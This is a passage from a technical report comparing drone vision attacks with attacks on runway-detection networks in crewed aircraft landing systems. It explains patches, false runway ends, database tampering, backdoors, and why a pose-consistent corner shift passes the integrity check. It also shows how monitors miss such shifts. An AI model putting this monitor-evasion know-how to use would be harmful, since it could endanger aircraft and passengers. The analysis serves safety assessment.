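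Theau and Ducoffe also looked for camera rolls that made the position error exceed 1,000 m, counting a missed runway as a failure. Rolls of about 15 degrees made 90% of images fail at distances under 2.6 km, while farther away it took about 30 degrees. This difference may come from the training data, because LARD 2.0 allows rolls of up to 30 degrees far from the runway but only 10 degrees close to it. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that a small, distant runway is easier to disturb, especially since rolling the whole image differs from adding a pattern to one part of it.

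These results show how far a corner error could move the estimated position, but not how easily a pattern could cause that error. A digital attacker can change any pixel, so foreshortening offers no protection against this. A physical attacker has to change the light coming from the ground the pixel covers, about 11 m² at 3 km. At that distance, 8 × 8 pixels cover nearly 700 m² of runway, while below a drone at 10 m they cover an 8 cm square. A bright lamp is an exception because it can affect a pixel without filling it.

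Fewer pixels might even help the defender. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images of just 8 × 16 pixels, and suggests that the small input may make it more robust to pixel changes. This design argument about taxiing may not carry over to an approach, where the software needs to locate the runway's corners precisely.

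As with a patch beside a landing pad, the error in pixels would have to grow during the approach to keep the distance error constant. To make the runway seem 200 m farther away, a pattern would have to shrink the runway's apparent width by about 4 pixels at 3 km and 114 pixels at 500 m. If the error stayed at 4 pixels, the distance error would fall from 200 m at 3 km to about 5 m at 500 m.

A large false shape on the ground would grow in the image at the same rate as the runway, so it would not have this problem. Valentin and colleagues show a case in which their 2025 network, with no attacker involved, placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. From 3 km before the threshold of the example runway, that error would span less than 4 pixels. A false runway end at a fixed place on the ground could cause the same position error throughout the approach, much as a displaced marker does for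 a drone.

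## Which drone findings apply to the systems that guide crewed aircraft to a runway?

The drone findings that depend on large shapes, stored measurements or access to software apply best to a runway approach, and those that depend on fine texture apply worst. Crewed aircraft rarely rely on a camera alone. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a design in which vision supplements both the instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft along radio beams from antennas near the runway, and satellite positioning combined with inertial sensors. The software compares the vision output with the other two sources, so a successful attack on the camera must cause an error that the comparison doesn't detect, or take place when they are unavailable.

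### False and mistaken runways

A photocopied marker fools a drone because the drone identifies the pad only by its printed code. Runways have painted numbers for pilots but no machine-readable identity code, so there is no code to copy. The guidance software relies instead on the runway's shape and on its position and dimensions in a database.

The nearest equivalent to a forged marker is another object that looks like the runway, and many airports already have one in the form of a second runway. The real images that Fritsch and colleagues used for training show 1.49 runways on average and up to four. The software that Theau and Ducoffe tested keeps the detection with the highest confidence, which could be a parallel runway. If both runways had the same dimensions, the computed position would be accurate but relative to the wrong runway.

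Even satellite positioning too coarse to detect a displaced marker would detect a switch to a runway 200 m away. Height errors are harder to detect this way, because an error of a few metres matters near the ground.

Incorrect runway dimensions in the database can cause the same error as a marker of the wrong size. If the database listed a runway as 10% shorter and 10% narrower than it is, every computed distance would be 10% too small. An aircraft 3 km from the threshold on a 3-degree approach is about 157 m up, but the software would compute 141 m. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground with radio waves, could reveal the difference over level ground.

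Ghazanfari and colleagues list tampering with navigation databases among the threats to aircraft. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for testing landing systems meant for very low visibility, can reproduce the resulting fault by changing the stored runway description without changing the simulated scene.

### Textures, edges and altered images

On a runway approach, the camera can make out a fine texture only in the last seconds, if at all. Differences in how cameras process images can also strongly affect how well a patch works, according to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. A long false edge or threshold would be visible from much farther away, but there appears to be no published test of one against a runway detector.

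Digital attacks avoid the problem of distance. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) tested seven attack methods on images from LARD, the public runway dataset. As a defence, they used adversarial training, in which a network learns from pairs of clean and attacked images. Five simulated participants trained a shared network by exchanging parameter updates instead of images, an approach called federated learning.

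| Test | Error, synthetic images | Error, real images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, full method | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacked images, full method | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Attacked images, no adversarial training | 43.9% | 48.5% |

In Li and colleagues' tests, adversarial training roughly halved the network's error on attacked synthetic images. But they used the same attack methods in training and testing, so the result does not show how well the network would perform against a new method. Their error figure also averages six quantities, including distance, roll and pitch, and cannot be converted into metres off the runway. They did not test physical patches.

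In their August 2026 study, Theau and Ducoffe also combined camera rolls of up to 10 degrees with contrast scaled by 0.7 to 1.4. Their search pushed the median position error past 1,000 m within two seconds of computing per image. A standard attack that follows the network's gradients levelled off at about 500 m, so a test that used only that attack would have made the system look more robust than it was.

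Some of these failures are less dangerous than they sound. The study counts a missed runway as an error of 5,000 m, but software that finds no runway can report that it has no position. The study also excludes local patches. It examines only single images, so it does not show whether an error would last long enough to change an aircraft's path.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attack requires access to the training process, but the attacker does not have to alter images after the camera captures them. Runway software may offer that access. Valentin and colleagues (2025) started with networks that other people had trained, and Li's group first trained its networks on road images. A fault in those earlier networks or images might survive later training. Federated training adds more participants who could supply poisoned data. Li's group discusses that risk, but its experiments measure attacks on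 test images, not planted triggers.

A physical trigger has to be visible to the camera, and a chessboard the size of the one in Ahmari's experiment would be too small to see at runway distances. But an attacker who controls the training could choose a long stripe or a bright lamp instead. The attacker could even choose a building that already stands near the target runway, so that nobody would have to enter the airfield. These possibilities are inferences, and there seems to be no published backdoor test on a runway detector.

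Ghazanfari and colleagues list two backdoor defences for aircraft cameras, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Researchers developed both for networks that classify images, so the defences might need changes to work on a network that outputs runway coordinates.

### How the integrity check compares runway points

Satellite receivers can detect a faulty signal by using more satellites than they need and checking whether the measurements agree. This method is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). In August 2025, Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners:

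1. The network estimates each corner's position in the image and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, which is its estimate of its own likely error.
2. The software finds the aircraft pose that best fits all four corners, giving more weight to coordinates with a small σ.
3. It calculates where the runway's known corners would appear from that pose.
4. It adds up the squared differences between the measured and calculated coordinates, each divided by its σ.
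5. It rejects the image if the total is above a threshold T.

The total is

S = Σ ( (measured − calculated) / σ )²

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, so two independent comparisons are left over. If the errors follow a normal distribution and σ is correct, the probability of a false alarm is

P(S > T) = e^(−T/2)

In a later study, Bruvik and colleagues used a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, which gives T = 23. At 30 images per second, an 80-second approach involves 2,400 checks, so about one approach in 42 would have a false alarm.

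That rate depends heavily on σ. The network from Valentin's group had a mean error of 0.8 pixels but was slightly overconfident, so the group suggests increasing σ by about 20%. If every σ were too small by that much, S would be 1.44 times its correct value, and the false-alarm probability would rise to about 1 in 3,000, or nearly one false alarm per approach.

To test the check, the group moved the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's output for every validation image. The totals were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no aircraft position could fit both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones. A false runway end painted on the ground might therefore trigger an alarm, at least if it were displaced that far.

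### Why a consistent error can pass

The check detects corners whose positions are inconsistent with each other, so it cannot detect an error that moves all of them to exactly where they would appear from a different aircraft position.

For small changes, let H be the matrix that converts a change in pose into shifts of the corners, and H† the matrix that finds the best-fitting pose change from those shifts. The part of an error e that remains visible to the check is

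r = (I − H·H†)·e

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves e unchanged. If the error imitates a pose change d, then e = H·d. Because H†·H = I,

r = H·d − H·H†·H·d = 0

The computed pose is wrong by d, but S is no larger than it would be without the error.

Suppose the near end of a runway is 3 km away, the far end is 6 km away, and the camera's focal length is 4,000 pixels. If the near corners shift sideways by 10 pixels and the far corners by 5, the measurements exactly match an aircraft 7.5 m to one side of its true position. If all four corners shift sideways by 10 pixels, the measurements match an aircraft whose nose points 0.14 degrees to one side. A camera that moved slightly in its mount could cause the second error without any attacker.

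Inertial sensors can help by supplying the aircraft's orientation. The equal shift would then no longer fit, because the known orientation would rule out a turn of the nose. But the 10-and-5-pixel shift would still fit, because it imitates a change of position.

An attacker might not need to move all four corners. Two corners have four coordinates, while the check has only two comparisons left over, so it cannot detect some combinations of shifts. The 184 m test also moved two corners, but did not include a search for those combinations.

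Bruvik and colleagues calculate error bounds, called protection levels, that allow for some undetected errors. If a bound is larger than the operation allows, the software marks vision as unavailable. Their method covers a fault in only one corner when it uses four corners and the orientation is unknown. Their formula implies that it could cover faults in two corners if another instrument supplied the orientation.

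Supplying the orientation also reduces the bounds on position error. In the simulation, the bounds on sideways and height errors were 24 to 52 m when the orientation was estimated from the camera image. When it was supplied, they fell to about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height at a distance of 2 km. The supplied orientation has to be accurate, because an error of 0.1 degrees in heading moves the computed sideways position by 5 m or more at 3 km.

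The bounds also assume that each corner fails independently, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Bruvik's group acknowledges that nobody has measured this rate for neural networks. Deliberate attacks violate the independence assumption because a false runway end moves two corners together.

An attacker who can alter images after capture could redraw the whole runway as it would look from a false position. Khazraei's group simulated a comparable stealthy attack on a drone. The altered images would pass the corner check, but the attacker would also have to falsify the satellite, inertial and ILS data, or wait until some of them were unavailable.

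### Monitors that look for unusual images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three other monitors on 2,212 synthetic LARD images:

- One uses satellite and inertial data to check that the aircraft is within the expected approach region.
- Another compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and variety of pixel values with those of the training images.
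- The last one compares the detector's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

The detector made errors on 20.2% of the images, partly because the group required its box to match the runway closely. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images with errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the detector handled correctly. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%. The internal-value monitor alone did almost as well, with an error rate of 18.1%, and rejected only 8% of the correctly handled images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

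The group did not test adversarial attacks. They expect the internal-value monitor to detect them, since an attacked image may otherwise look normal. A false edge on the ground would probably change the image's overall brightness and colour too little to trigger the image monitor. False satellite signals could also mislead the monitor that checks the aircraft's position.

### What the rest of the aircraft and airport can catch

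The instrument landing system (ILS) is the most independent check on a camera, because its radio beams do not depend on the runway's appearance or on satellite signals. Satellite positioning is less independent. If the flight plan names the wrong runway, satellite guidance leads the aircraft there and the camera finds a runway where the software expects one, so the two agree despite the error.

These checks may also be missing when the aircraft most depends on vision. Theau and Ducoffe describe vision-based landing as a backup for when GPS or the ILS is degraded, jammed or unavailable. An attacker who jammed the satellite signals could therefore make the aircraft rely more on its camera while removing one of the checks on that camera.

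Inertial sensors would reveal a sudden jump in the vision-based position. They would not reveal a constant sideways offset, just as a drone's sensors do not reveal a displaced marker. If the software used the camera's position to correct the inertial estimate, a slowly growing error in that position could also carry over into the estimate.

Combining vision with instruments does not guarantee that the instruments will override faulty vision outputs. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) tested a simulated landing system in which vision supplemented the instrument data. A search still found starting conditions in which the vision algorithm gave unreasonable outputs and the landing violated a requirement.

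*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) lists two-pilot crews among the current safeguards, but says the industry is moving towards single-pilot operations. Pilots who look out of the window see the real runway, so altered image data would not deceive them. A texture patch would probably look like odd paint to them, but a convincing false threshold could fool both the pilots and the camera.

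Pilots can also abandon a landing, climb away and try again, as a drone can. This is called a go-around, and airliners carry reserve fuel for it. But a person or a monitoring system has to notice the error in time. On a basic ILS approach in low cloud, pilots may not see the runway until they are about 60 m (200 feet) up, which leaves about 16 seconds before touchdown at 70 m/s on a 3-degree approach. If the deception is still in place, a second camera-guided approach could fail in the same way, so the crew would need different guidance or another airport.

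Fences, patrols and runway inspections make it difficult to paint a large pattern on a major runway unnoticed. Small airfields may have less protection, and the land before a runway is often outside the fence. Physical security does not stop a backdoor or a change to a database.

**Certification.** Aviation authorities require evidence that a system is safe before it enters service, and this requirement could expose some weaknesses that a drone maker might never look for. According to the 2026 study by Valentin and colleagues, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for data-driven systems to build and monitor their own representation of the situation. How to provide evidence of safety for a neural network remains an open problem. Certification tests could also miss an error in the network if the test images came from the same compromised source as the training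 images.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) derives a mathematically guaranteed limit on the pose error for flat objects of known shape, such as runway markings. The limit holds only while the whole object is visible and the image differs from the predicted one by no more than a set number of pixels. The first condition fails, even without an attacker, when the near end of the object leaves the frame. An attacker could break the second by changing enough of the scene.

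### The findings compared

| Finding from drones | Runway approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A copied marker is accepted as genuine | Unlikely | Runways have no machine-readable code to copy |
| A displaced or lookalike target moves the landing point | Partly applicable | Software can choose the wrong runway, but satellite positioning or the ILS can reveal a large displacement |
| A wrong stored size distorts distance | Likely to apply | The geometry is the same, though a radio altimeter could reveal the error |
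| A fine-textured patch misleads the network | Unlikely | The camera cannot make out the texture for most of the approach |
| A large false edge or threshold misleads the network | Untested | It would be visible from far away, but nobody seems to have tried it on a runway detector |
| Changes to the image data cause errors | Likely to apply | Digital attacks have worked on runway images, although the attacker needs access to the image data |
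| A backdoor responds to a visual trigger | Untested | Training may offer access, but a physical trigger has to be visible from far away |
| Consistent false data avoids alarms | Partly applicable | It can pass the corner check, but the attacker must also falsify the other instruments or wait until they are unavailable |
| Monitoring detects inconsistent measurements | Likely to apply | The corner check detected a 184 m error at the far end, but a consistent shift can pass |
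| False alarms limit a monitor's usefulness | Likely to apply | Three monitors together rejected 39% of correctly handled runway images |
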